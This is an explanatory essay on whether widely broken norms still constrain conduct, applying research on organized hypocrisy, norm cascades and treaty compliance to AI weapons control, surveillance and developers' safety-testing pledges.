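# Do widely violated norms still constrain how AI is developed and used?

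## What it means for a broken norm to constrain

Governments and companies have made many public promises about artificial intelligence (AI). Governments say that people must keep control over weapons and that states must limit mass surveillance. The companies that build the most capable AI systems say they test these systems for dangers before release. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI alone. Few of these promises carry a penalty, and those who make them often break them. Scholars of international relations, mostly studying human rights, arms and trade, have long debated whether such promises affect conduct at all. They disagree largely about how to recognize a strong norm and what to compare a violator's conduct with.

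### Norms, violations and penalties

A norm is a shared standard of how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) explain in *Norms* that it differs from a habit or a preference because it rests on shared expectations about appropriate conduct. A general who reads every target list twice has a habit, but if other officers would think less of a general who read a list only once, the army has a norm. Legislators and treaty negotiators write some norms into law, but many never become law.

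An actor professes a norm when it says publicly that it accepts the norm. Compliance is conduct that meets the norm, and a violation is conduct that breaks a norm the actor has accepted or that others hold it to. An actor revises a norm when it openly changes it. Suppose a company promises to test each new model for a month. It violates the norm if it releases a model after a week, but revises the norm if it first announces that it will now test for only a week. Testing falls by the same amount in both cases, but an observer who looks only for gaps between words and deeds will miss the revision.

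Enforcement means a penalty from a body with the authority to impose one, such as a court or regulator. Bad press and lost customers may hurt a company more than a fine would, but they are not enforcement, because they don't depend on such authority.

People have beliefs about what others should do and about what others actually do. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe compliance with a norm as conditional on both, with actors conforming when they expect others to comply and to approve of compliance. Every developer in an industry might think that skipping safety tests is wrong but suspect that its rivals skip them, and that suspicion could be enough to stop the testing even if it were false. Experiments on climate change by Bolsen and colleagues, which Dal Mastio and Panizza summarize, suggest that discouragement has the stronger effect. Messages that the public opposed climate action made people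 significantly less willing to act, while messages of support had only modest effects.

### Why counting violations is not enough

International law forbids slavery and no government defends it, yet by common estimates tens of millions of people live in slavery. Whether the norm looks dead or secure depends on whether one looks only at the violations or only at the law.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that a norm can survive violations because its force comes mainly from the fact that those it binds accept an obligation, and only secondarily from enforcement. A violation therefore calls for a justification. They suggest that when the United States broke the international ban on torture, the breach could even have strengthened the ban, provided that Washington defended its conduct as a valid exception or that other states condemned it. But they add that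 if violation is constant, the parties stop trusting that anyone feels bound. They consider a norm to be eroding when violations become widespread and the parties no longer describe them as violations.

Words alone are just as poor a guide. Simmons and Jo (2019) point out in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* that states vote for the same resolution for very different reasons, and that a resolution may reflect compromise more than conviction. Some governments engage in what Sweijs and Romansky call norm signalling, which means professing a norm to gain reputation or a seat in the discussion without changing their behaviour.

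Deitelhoff and Zimmermann later proposed four signs by which to judge a norm's robustness, meaning its overall strength. Dal Mastio and Panizza list them as follows:

- acceptance in words, in treaties or in public debate;
- the reactions of third parties to violations, for example sanctions;
- compliance, in the sense that consistent behaviour has spread;
- implementation, meaning that institutions have built the norm into their own rules and procedures.

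Armies might break two norms equally often, say in 30 percent of cases. If they hide their violations of the first, other states protest, and defence ministries write the rule into their training manuals, few people would expect it to have the same future as a norm that armies break openly, without objection, and that no manual mentions. The violation rate is also hard to measure when violators have reason to hide, and better monitoring can make the recorded rate rise while conduct improves.

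No formula combines the four signs into a score. Simmons and Jo agree with an earlier scholar, Richard Price, that no quantitative threshold marks when state practice has settled a norm, and *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that different measures have often led researchers to competing conclusions. Simmons and Jo would also consider how diverse a norm's supporters are, and they compare supporters to the assets in an investment portfolio. If the states backing a ban on war crimes were all neighbours and all vulnerable to violent rebels, one wave of rebellion could lead them all to drop it. A promise backed by only a handful of competing AI companies looks exposed in the same way, since one rival's breakthrough puts pressure on all of them at once.

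Their own test case was international criminal law, which holds individuals responsible for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. They found that the core norms were robust but that their application was disputed. The difference matters because an actor can dispute whether a norm covers a particular case without questioning the norm itself, as *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) explains.

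### What would have happened anyway

Even a norm that scores well on all four signs may change nothing. Almost every government condemns cannibalism and almost nobody practises it, but the condemnation probably explains little of the restraint. To say that a norm constrains is to make a claim about a world that nobody can observe:

constraint = compliance with the norm in place − compliance there would have been without it

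A high rate of compliance can thus go with no constraint, and a low rate with a good deal of it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this problem against scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They tell a story about a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals are worth paying for. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

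Their remedy is to ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger threats to sustain them. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent if they had no agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts those tariffs by 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Good compliance without enforcement may therefore mean only that the parties promised little.

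Suppose ten companies build AI systems, and six of them sign a pledge to test their systems before release. Five of the six signers (83 percent) run the tests, compared with one of the four non-signers (25 percent). The pledge would look effective even if those five had already budgeted for the tests and would have run them anyway. In that case, it constrained no one and only showed outsiders which companies were going to test. Now suppose ten companies sign a pledge to run a much more expensive test, which none of them would otherwise have run. Four run it and six don't. The second pledge has a violation rate of 60 percent, compared with 17 percent for the first, but it is the only one that changed what any company did.

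Political scientists have debated this problem using data on Article VIII of the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments abroad for imports and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Governments bound by the article restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 percent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76 percent) for governments not bound by it. Beth Simmons, who assembled the data, adjusted for the differences she could measure between the two groups and in 2000 still credited the commitment with reducing restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

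Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that governments choose whether to sign, as if patients in a drug trial chose whether to take the drug. The IMF encourages a country to accept the article once it has lifted its restrictions, so the countries that sign tend to be those already complying. Consistent with this, among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signature, and during those years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries already bound. Von Stein then used a statistical model that accounts for factors that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the legal obligation itself did little to constrain governments.

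Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that selection did not explain most of the drop from 27 percentage points to von Stein's corrected figure, which they put at 13. They attributed much of the drop to other choices in the model, above all the treatment of time. When they held those choices fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from about 16 points to 13 for countries one year past their last restriction. When they compared signatories with very similar countries that had not signed, they found effects near the original size. They also rejected the choice in von Stein's title between constraining and screening. A treaty can screen out governments that do not intend to comply and still constrain the others when a crisis tempts them to break it, because they have staked their reputations on complying. And a government that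 brings its policies into line because it plans to sign is arguably already responding to the treaty.

That last point is fair, but it makes the effect harder to identify, since the same fall in restrictions can now support either side. The exchange does establish a narrower point. In Simmons and Hopkins's own rerun of von Stein's model, the commitment made a difference of 10 to 13 points for countries that had restricted payments within the past year, and of about one point for countries that had gone two or more years without restrictions. If the article constrained anyone, it was mainly governments that were tempted to restrict payments.

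The data on promises about AI are much worse than this, because they cover few actors and few years, and a great deal is kept secret. Evidence of constraint therefore has to come from less direct signs, such as what a violator tried to hide, what it changed after exposure, and what it gave up despite plainly wanting it.

### A simple decision rule

The reasons an actor might have for keeping a norm can be set out in one line. The rule is an illustration and all its numbers are invented. An actor complies when

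c < m + p·r + d·q·F

On the left, c is what the actor gives up by complying. On the right, m is the actor's own attachment to the norm, p is the chance that a violation is discovered, and r is the loss of reputation if it is. The last term covers possible later enforcement, where q is the chance of punishment, F is the size of the penalty, and d is a discount for the delay.

Suppose an actor has no attachment to the norm, so m = 0, and let c = 10, p = 0.3, r = 15, d = 0.7, q = 0.2 and F = 50. Reputation contributes 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, and later punishment contributes 0.7 × 0.2 × 50 = 7. The sum is 11.5, which exceeds 10, so the actor complies. Without the prospect of punishment, only 4.5 remains, and the actor breaks the norm. With the other numbers unchanged, any chance of punishment above about 16 percent is enough to make this actor comply. The punishment can also be distant, since a discount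 of 0.7 corresponds to a delay of about seven years at the 5 percent interest rate that Downs and colleagues assume in their tariff model.

The same actor can break the norm often and still be constrained by it. Suppose it faces ten decisions, in which the burden of complying is 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. If the right-hand side is 11.5, the actor complies in the five decisions with the smallest burden and violates the norm in the other five. With reputation alone, the right-hand side is 4.5 and the actor complies in two. If the right-hand side is zero, it never complies. The norm therefore changes five decisions even though the actor violates it half the time, and three of those five depend on a punishment that has not happened and may never happen.

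People can try to change each of these quantities. Inspections and leaks raise p, and Sweijs and Romansky identify secrecy as an obstacle to checking compliance in military AI. A public commitment raises r, if Simmons and Hopkins are right about reputation. Deeper promises raise c. But the rule is crude. It treats a ministry or a company as a single calculating mind. It also treats the quantities as independent, although exposure makes punishment more likely and r shrinks once everybody else is breaking the norm too. And it fits badly with people who would never consider a violation, for whom m is effectively unlimited.

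### The AI norms at issue

The AI norms that actors most conspicuously profess without reliable enforcement are these:

- people keep control over the use of force;
- governments limit mass surveillance, including surveillance that uses AI;
- developers test their most capable models for severe risks before release, and keep to the safeguards in their published safety policies.

Three questions apply to each norm. Does it change how anyone behaves? Does it prepare enforcement by giving later courts, regulators or legislatures a standard to apply? Or does it excuse defection by giving an actor respectable cover for what it wanted to do anyway?

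## Organized hypocrisy: how a rule can last while it is broken

Organized hypocrisy is a lasting situation in which actors uphold a norm in words but regularly break it. The scholars who developed the idea used the term mostly to describe this behavior rather than condemn it, and some thought the arrangement was useful. Researchers studying schools, hospitals and town councils first explained why many actors that keep breaking a promise neither start keeping it nor drop it. Political scientists later extended these explanations to states.

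### Why organizations separate words from deeds

Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked in *Institutionalized Organizations* why organizations have so many offices, policies and procedures that do little for their work. They answered that organizations need legitimacy as well as efficiency. An organization that has the structures the public, its funders and the courts expect attracts money and trust, even if those structures do not improve its work.

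But these structures often get in the way. A bus company has to serve its required routes even when few people ride. Because rules are general, the curriculum a government prescribes may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. Outsiders also make conflicting demands.

Meyer and Rowan considered four ways to resolve the conflict and found a flaw in each. An organization that refuses the demands loses support and may be unable to prove that it is efficient. If it follows every rule to the letter and cuts off outsiders, people inside and outside soon notice that it can't manage its business. If it openly admits that the rules don't fit the work, it destroys the legitimacy the rules were meant to provide. If it promises reform, it concedes that its present structure is not valid.

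Organizations instead decouple, meaning that they keep the formal rules but let daily practice depart from them. Managers delegate work to professionals they do not watch closely. They state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results, so hospitals report on treating patients rather than curing them. Inspection becomes ceremonial, because a thorough inspection would record the gap between rules and practice. Meanwhile, staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job properly. Meyer and Rowan deny that this is fraud. People who have publicly committed to the official account also work behind the scenes to make things turn out well, so a decoupled rule may still prompt some real effort.

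In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, the Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson (1986) looks more closely at what organizations offer to audiences that want incompatible things. He separates talk, decisions and products, and describes a Swedish city whose voters wanted many large investments when it could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school at the top and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school second to last. The budget a month later included four projects, but not the school or the project ranked below it. Over the following year, the city carried out one project, a new town hall.

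The city's politicians spoke in favour of the school, approved some other projects, and funded only the town hall. Talk and decisions take little money until somebody acts on them, while buildings are expensive, so a city that cannot build what everyone wants can still give most groups something. Nobody has to be insincere, since different departments and parties may each speak honestly for their own side. The speed of the reversal after the election makes it less likely that the politicians simply changed their minds when money ran short.

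Brunsson goes further than Meyer and Rowan, claiming that talk in one direction can make action in the other direction easier. He points out that the most extensive nationalization of Swedish industry came under a liberal government, which had taken office after 44 years of socialist rule, and suggests that a reassuring ideology may have compensated for the controversial policy. *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (Brunsson, 1989) argues more generally that systematic conflict between ideology and action can help an organization keep its legitimacy and survive. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency*, a later essay in this tradition, introduces the term "reverse coupling" for actions that counteract ambitious talk and so compensate for it.

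If this is right, a promise can make the promised conduct less likely. A defence ministry that often speaks about human control over weapons might therefore meet less resistance when it buys a more autonomous one. Brunsson's cases show that such compensation is plausible, but they cover only a few Swedish municipalities and governments, so they cannot show how common it is.

A gap between words and deeds does not prove bad faith either. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) conducted 169 interviews with company executives about how their firms responded to outside pressure. They concluded that decoupling can happen without any manager intending it, when a firm is trying to learn what to do and its critics and supporters make inconsistent, fast-changing demands.

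### Decoupling inside AI companies

By the early 2020s many technology companies had published principles of AI ethics and hired people to apply them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied what happened to these employees. They observed talks, conferences and webinars for about 40 hours in 2022 and conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on AI ethics. The study describes the industry before leading developers published their policies on testing for severe risks, and most of the work it covers concerned fairness and bias.

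Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled time and money and had launch dates to meet. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Companies also rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness had no agreed number. Engineers given a tool for measuring fairness asked whether they needed to reach 80 or 85 percent, and often nobody could tell them. Constant reorganization, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the personal relationships the ethics staff depended on.

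A director at a large company told an interviewer that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have believed what he said, which would fit the good faith that Meyer and Rowan describe.

Ali and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decoupling. A company may have a policy and not follow it, or it may follow a policy that has little to do with the outcome. They expected AI ethics to be prone to the second kind, because the results of ethics work are hard to measure and because outsiders now treat an unused policy as a moral failure. A company could likewise run every safety test it had promised and then release the model whatever the results, and someone who checked only whether the tests took place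 would record full compliance.

The principles still had some effect, because ethics staff who joined a project early sometimes changed its direction. One researcher rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. But success depended on persuasion and on who happened to be on the team, and some of those who objected loudly felt they were risking their careers. The sample also calls for some caution, since many of the more than 150 people the interviewer contacted declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The interviews show how decoupling worked in these companies, but not how often a principle changed a product.

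### Krasner's account of sovereignty

In *Sovereignty*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1999) applied Brunsson's idea to what may be the most basic norm between states, that each governs its own territory. He argued that rulers had professed this norm for centuries and violated it throughout. Krasner (2001) restates the argument in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*.

The idea of organized hypocrisy starts from a distinction by James March and Johan Olsen between two logics of action. Under a logic of appropriateness, people do what their role and the rules require, as when an officer refuses to shell a hospital because officers do not do such things. Under a logic of consequences, people weigh what they stand to gain or lose, so the officer might refuse for fear of a trial. In the decision rule of the previous section, m roughly represents appropriateness, and the other terms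 represent consequences.

Krasner also distinguishes kinds of sovereignty that people often confuse. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which brings the right to sign treaties. Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. It is named after the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, although Krasner argues that the peace had almost nothing to do with it, since the treaties regulated religious practice inside the German states. A state can have either kind without the other. Other governments recognized communist Poland, but for a time its defence minister was a marshal of the Soviet army.

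Krasner distinguishes four ways outsiders come to exercise authority inside a state, according to whether anyone ends up worse off and whether one party's conduct depends on the other's.

| Way | Is anyone worse off? | Does conduct depend on the other party? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | No | No | A human rights treaty |
| Contract | No | Yes | A loan with conditions on domestic policy |
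| Coercion | Yes | Yes | Economic sanctions to end apartheid |
| Imposition | Yes | No | Soviet-installed governments in eastern Europe |

Greece went through several of these. When it became independent in 1832, Britain, France and Russia imposed a monarchy and chose the king, an under-age Bavarian prince. They also provided a loan of 60 million francs, and Greece had to pledge that its treasury would pay the interest and principal before anything else. In 1838 a French administrator took charge of the country's finances. Greece defaulted, and partly for that reason could raise no new loans in the middle of the century.

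Greek borrowing picked up after 1878, but lenders wanted security, so Greece pledged them the customs revenue of several ports and the income from state monopolies on goods such as salt, matches and playing cards. A loan in 1887 allowed the lenders to set up a company to supervise the pledged revenue. Ten years later Greece lost a war with Turkey over Crete and could pay neither its creditors nor the indemnity Turkey demanded. Germany and France pressed for international control, and the Greek government gave in once it saw no other way to get new money. A commission with one member from each major power took complete control of the revenues needed for the debt. One member of the Greek parliament argued that the commission had suspended the country's independence.

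Greece lost much of its Westphalian sovereignty by using its international legal sovereignty, since only a recognized government could sign such agreements. The loans also show why the hypocrisy could be stable. A strict ban on outside control would have deprived Greece of credit, while abolishing the norm of independence would have removed whatever protection it still gave. Krasner argues in *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2010) that the hypocrisy has lasted because the actors who matter have had no incentive to bring principles and conduct closer together. He thought this could change if the most powerful states faced a threat to their core security that did not fit within the existing rules.

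Krasner concludes that consequences usually prevail over appropriateness in international politics, for three reasons. Some states are much stronger than others. Rulers answer to people at home, whose norms may differ from international ones. And when rules conflict or are unclear, there is no authority above states to settle the matter. For example, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 endorsed both non-intervention and human rights, so a government that pressed Moscow about its dissidents could cite human rights, and Moscow could cite non-intervention in reply.

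### What a count of violations leaves out

Krasner admits that his examples of lending and coercion support only modest conclusions, because all of them were violations. He offers the major peace settlements from Westphalia to the 1995 Dayton accords on Bosnia as a fairer test, and every one of them breached some state's autonomy. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, replies that this still leaves out the ordinary occasions when nobody interfered. He suggests multiplying the number of states by the areas of policy they govern and by the years they govern them.

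How common violations of sovereignty appear depends on whether we count states or the areas of policy they govern. In an invented example, 190 states each govern ten areas of policy, which gives 1,900 cases in a year. If outsiders control two areas in each of 60 states, they breach the norm in only 120 cases, or about 6 percent, but they violate the sovereignty of nearly a third of all states. Krasner's claim that violation is routine and Philpott's claim that respect is the normal condition could therefore both be true.

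Philpott's main objection is that compliance is the wrong measure. Norms of sovereignty also determine who counts as a state. Without them, no one could say that a foreign commission had intruded on Greece, because there would be no recognized entity with a right to be left alone. Scholars call such rules constitutive and usually compare them to the rules of chess, which create the game. Philpott thinks this also explains why states keep returning to a norm they so often break, a question Krasner leaves open.

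Krasner replies that sovereignty does not work like chess. A player who moves a bishop like a rook is no longer playing chess, but a ruler who lets foreign bondholders manage his finances is still acting in a way others can understand, and his state may still count as sovereign. Krasner could add that governments have bent even the rules of recognition, since India belonged to the United Nations while it was still a colony. Philpott accepts that sovereignty differs from chess but prefers to compare it to informal basketball, in which players foul constantly but could not foul at all if the game had no rules.

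Krasner's reply is a strong argument against the idea that constitutive rules determine what states do. It is a much weaker one against the idea that they determine who gets to act, and he concedes that rulers have honoured recognition more consistently than autonomy. A norm can therefore get a weak state into negotiations and still fail to protect it there. A norm about AI could have a similar effect if, for example, companies had to profess it before governments would admit them to the talks where the rules are written.

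Krasner's case has another gap. Even if interests prevailed whenever a norm was broken, the norm may still have had influence when it was kept. Philpott notes that Krasner himself thinks some governments sign human rights treaties because signing is what a modern state does, which looks like a logic of appropriateness.

### What hypocrisy does for the powerful

Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, quotes Krasner's remark that in a world of conflicting norms "clubs can always be trump", but adds that power without authority uses up resources and is hard to sustain. Rulers need less force when people regard them as legitimate. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, explains that a state with no equal, such as the United States after the Cold War, wants others to accept its power as legitimate, which only they can do. To win their acceptance,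 it professes general principles and builds institutions around them, but then finds it hard to control how those institutions develop.

The principles of the United States eventually conflict with its interests or with each other. If it kept all of them, it would have to give up useful allies, and if it renounced them, it would lose the legitimacy that makes its power easier to use. Some hypocrisy lets it avoid both outcomes. Farrell and Finnemore argue in *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs* that it would be unworkable and probably dangerous for the United States to refuse to work with any leader whose country did bad things. But too much hypocrisy undermines the legitimacy it was meant to save, a danger they had earlier connected with leaks of American secrets.

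Those who expose hypocrisy are also in an awkward position. Millar (2024), in *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*, argues that the charge makes sense only if the accuser accepts the principle, and that it shifts attention from whether the principle is good to whether the accused is consistent. An actor can therefore answer the charge by revising the norm.

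In January 2026 the prime minister of Canada announced that his country would stop pretending that the strongest states followed the rules-based international order. Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, compared Canada to a greengrocer in a 1978 essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel. The greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his shop window every morning to avoid trouble, though neither he nor anyone else believes it, and the system persists because every shopkeeper does the same. Carney said Canada had known that the strongest states exempted themselves from the rules when convenient, but had mostly kept quiet because American power also supplied open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. He said this bargain had stopped working once great powers began to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons.

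In the same speech, Carney reaffirmed the norms themselves, including sovereignty, human rights and the ban on the use of force outside the United Nations Charter. But he gave up the claim that the order worked as advertised, and he called on countries like his own to hold allies and rivals to the same standards. That will be difficult because his government still faces the kind of conflicting demands that Brunsson described. He also announced new strategic partnerships with China and Qatar, and said that not every partner would share all of Canada's values.

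Berry and Shelton (2026), in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*, reported that the audience gave Carney a standing ovation. GPPi's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism and Honesty* (2026) welcomed his admission of double standards as overdue but found his use of Havel to make the case less than honest. The comparison is generous to Canada, because Havel's greengrocer wanted to be left alone, while Canada, by Carney's own account, had prospered under the order it was now describing as partly false.

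Havel and Krasner also give different reasons why such an arrangement might last. In Carney's retelling of Havel, it lasts because everyone is willing to keep up the pretence, and the illusion begins to crack when even one person stops. In Krasner's account, it lasts because of the incentives of the powerful, which do not change when a middle power stops pretending. Carney seemed to allow for this when he urged other middle powers to act together, since the effect of one country's candour depends heavily on how many others follow.

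## How support for a norm tips, and how news of violations can reverse it

Many actors decide whether to follow a norm by watching what others do. When most are waiting for somebody else to move first, support for the norm can stay low for decades and then spread within a few years. Violations can spread in the same way, and news of them can speed up or stop that spread.

### How norms spread between states

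*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a successful international norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization.

While a norm is emerging, a few committed people try to persuade states to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink call such campaigners norm entrepreneurs, and find it hard to explain them without empathy, altruism or belief in a cause. Campaigners also need an organization to work through, and they have to persuade powerful states because they can rarely coerce them.

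A cascade begins once enough states have adopted the norm. Those states, along with international organizations and campaigners, praise governments that join and criticize those that don't, sometimes backing the criticism with sanctions. Governments then join even when nobody at home is asking them to, because foreign approval makes them look more legitimate to their own citizens. They also want to show that they belong, and their leaders want others to think well of them.

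Many norms never reach internalization, the stage at which people have stopped arguing about them. At that stage, professional training and habit keep a norm going, and officials may never consider doing anything else.

Women's suffrage shows how adoption of a norm can speed up. Twenty countries granted women the vote between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations.

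Those first twenty states were about a third of all states at the time, and Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely tips before a third of states have adopted it. The ban on anti-personnel landmines fits this estimate. About 60 states, again roughly a third, supported it by May 1997, and by their count 124 signed the treaty that December, though several European states have since withdrawn. Which states joined also mattered. Britain and France produced landmines, so their support in mid-1997 counted for more than support from a country that had never made or used them. South Africa's support carried weight because the country had moral standing under Nelson Mandela.

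The landmine treaty spread even though the United States refused to join. Petrova argues that this treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions spread quickly partly because major military powers opposed them. But a ban that spreads without the strongest armies may do little to restrain them. A norm on military AI could likewise attract many signatories but not the countries whose weapons matter most.

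The one-third figure should be treated with some caution. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. A fair test of the figure would have to include norms that gained the support of a third of states and then stalled.

The motives that drive a cascade can also produce organized hypocrisy. A government that joins to win approval gets much of that approval when it signs, whatever it does later. For the same reason, the spread of safety frameworks among AI developers does not by itself show how many meant to follow through.

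### How one actor can start or stop a cascade

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) offers one explanation of why support can tip. In his model, each actor has a threshold, the number of others who must act before it is worthwhile for that actor to do the same. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone.

An actor's threshold is the number of others who must adopt a norm before that actor will. If 100 actors have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them end up adopting the norm. The actor with threshold 0 adopts it first, which is enough for the actor with threshold 1, then the actor with threshold 2, and so on. But if the actor with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first actor would adopt the norm, because nobody would be willing to be second. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51.

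The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of actors who have adopted the norm by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. Adoption stops once this share no longer changes from one step to the next, which first happens where F(r) = r.

The same result can occur with a less artificial set of thresholds. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people act if the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2, and nearly all of them act if it is just over 12.2. An observer who saw the two outcomes would probably conclude that the groups held very different views, although their thresholds were almost identical.

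Granovetter's example was a riot, so he was modelling the spread of violations from the start. His model can also show why a violation rate is a poor guide to a norm's future. Two invented industries each have 100 companies, ten of which break a norm whatever the others do. In the first industry, each of the other 90 would break it only after seeing 40 others do so. In the second, two companies would break it only after seeing 11 others do so, and the remaining 88 would need to see 12, 13 and so on up to 99, with one company at each number.

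| | First industry | Second industry |
|---|---|---|
| Violators at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Violators after one more company defects | 11 | 100 |
| Extra defections needed for complete collapse | 30 | 1 |

Both industries could report a violation rate of 10 percent for years. If one more company then stopped complying, perhaps after a change of chief executive, the norm would collapse in the second industry and hardly weaken in the first. To tell the two industries apart beforehand, an observer would need to know how companies would react to violations that have not happened yet.

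Real actors don't follow thresholds this strictly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each actor sometimes act before reaching its threshold or fail to act after passing it. In one version, an actor still has about a 12 percent chance of acting when participation in its group is ten percentage points below its threshold. In their simulations, this randomness made outcomes easier to predict, because somebody usually acted early at the point where the cascade would otherwise have stopped. The effect was much stronger in large groups, so it is less reassuring when the actors are a handful of AI companies.

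Thresholds are also hard to observe because people misstate their wishes in public when they fear the consequences of honesty. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. Macy and Evtushenko mention it as one explanation for why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as surprises. Havel's greengrocer does this with the slogan in his window, and his neighbours may overestimate how many people believe it.

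A norm that everyone praises may have few private supporters, and could collapse as soon as a few people admit they don't support it. Support can also be hidden. For example, engineers at an AI company might privately want longer safety tests but keep quiet because each thinks the others would object. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* points out that it is difficult to know whether a norm reflects what people currently want. Historical cases of sudden change do not show which model of norm change would have predicted them, so researchers have turned to experiments.

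### A committed minority in the laboratory

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. The participants didn't know how large their group was, but every group soon settled on one name.

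The researchers then added people who had secret instructions to keep using a new name. In the five groups where these people made up less than 25 percent of the total, they failed every time, and an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, where they made up between 25 and 31 percent, most of the ordinary participants switched each time. In one pair of groups, one more person made the difference between failure and success.

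Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent threshold is not universal. In their model, the threshold is higher when people take more past encounters into account, since this makes an established convention harder to overturn. Earlier theoretical work had put the figure as low as 10 percent, and observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30 or even 40 percent.

The experiment shows that a minority with no special power can overturn a convention. But participants had no reason to prefer one name for a face to another, and all of them wanted to match their partner. That makes the convention closer to a technical standard, such as which side of the road to drive on, than to most norms about AI. A safety test, for example, takes time and money, and a company may gain most by skipping it while its rivals still run theirs.

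### What people do when others' words and deeds conflict

When many actors violate a professed norm, people hear that everyone approves of it but see that many do not follow it. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested which of the two matters more. They used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with another player, who has no say. Before the dictators decided, the researchers led them to expect either fairness or selfishness from other dictators.

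*Do the Right Thing* reports that when the two kinds of expectation conflicted, what players thought other dictators did significantly predicted their own choices. What they thought others considered right had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the first expectation. This suggests that professed norms matter less than they do in Dal Mastio and Panizza's view, in which compliance depends on both expectations. On this evidence, a company that hears all its rivals endorse safety testing, and then learns that most of them skip it, would probably skip it too.

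The finding concerns small, private decisions about money, in which nobody could criticize the dictator afterwards. Endorsement may matter more when it gives critics something to quote. Even so, a government's endorsement of a principle it is known to break will probably do little to persuade other governments to comply.

Violating one norm may also weaken others. Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, describes field experiments in which graffiti, litter and abandoned shopping carts led passers-by to break other rules. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* examines what makes this more likely, in the laboratory and in the workplace. If companies respond as passers-by do, AI developers that see rivals ignore websites' rules for automated crawlers might take their own safety promises less seriously.

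### Whether ignorance protects norms

In 1968 the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued that societies benefit from not knowing how often people break their norms, which he called the preventive effect of ignorance. As Opp explains in *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation*, people comply because they believe that violations are rare, so the authorities seldom need to punish anyone. If credible evidence then shows that violations are common, people comply less and stop accepting the norm, and the burden of punishment grows. Popitz concluded that a society that uncovered every deviation would ruin its own norms.

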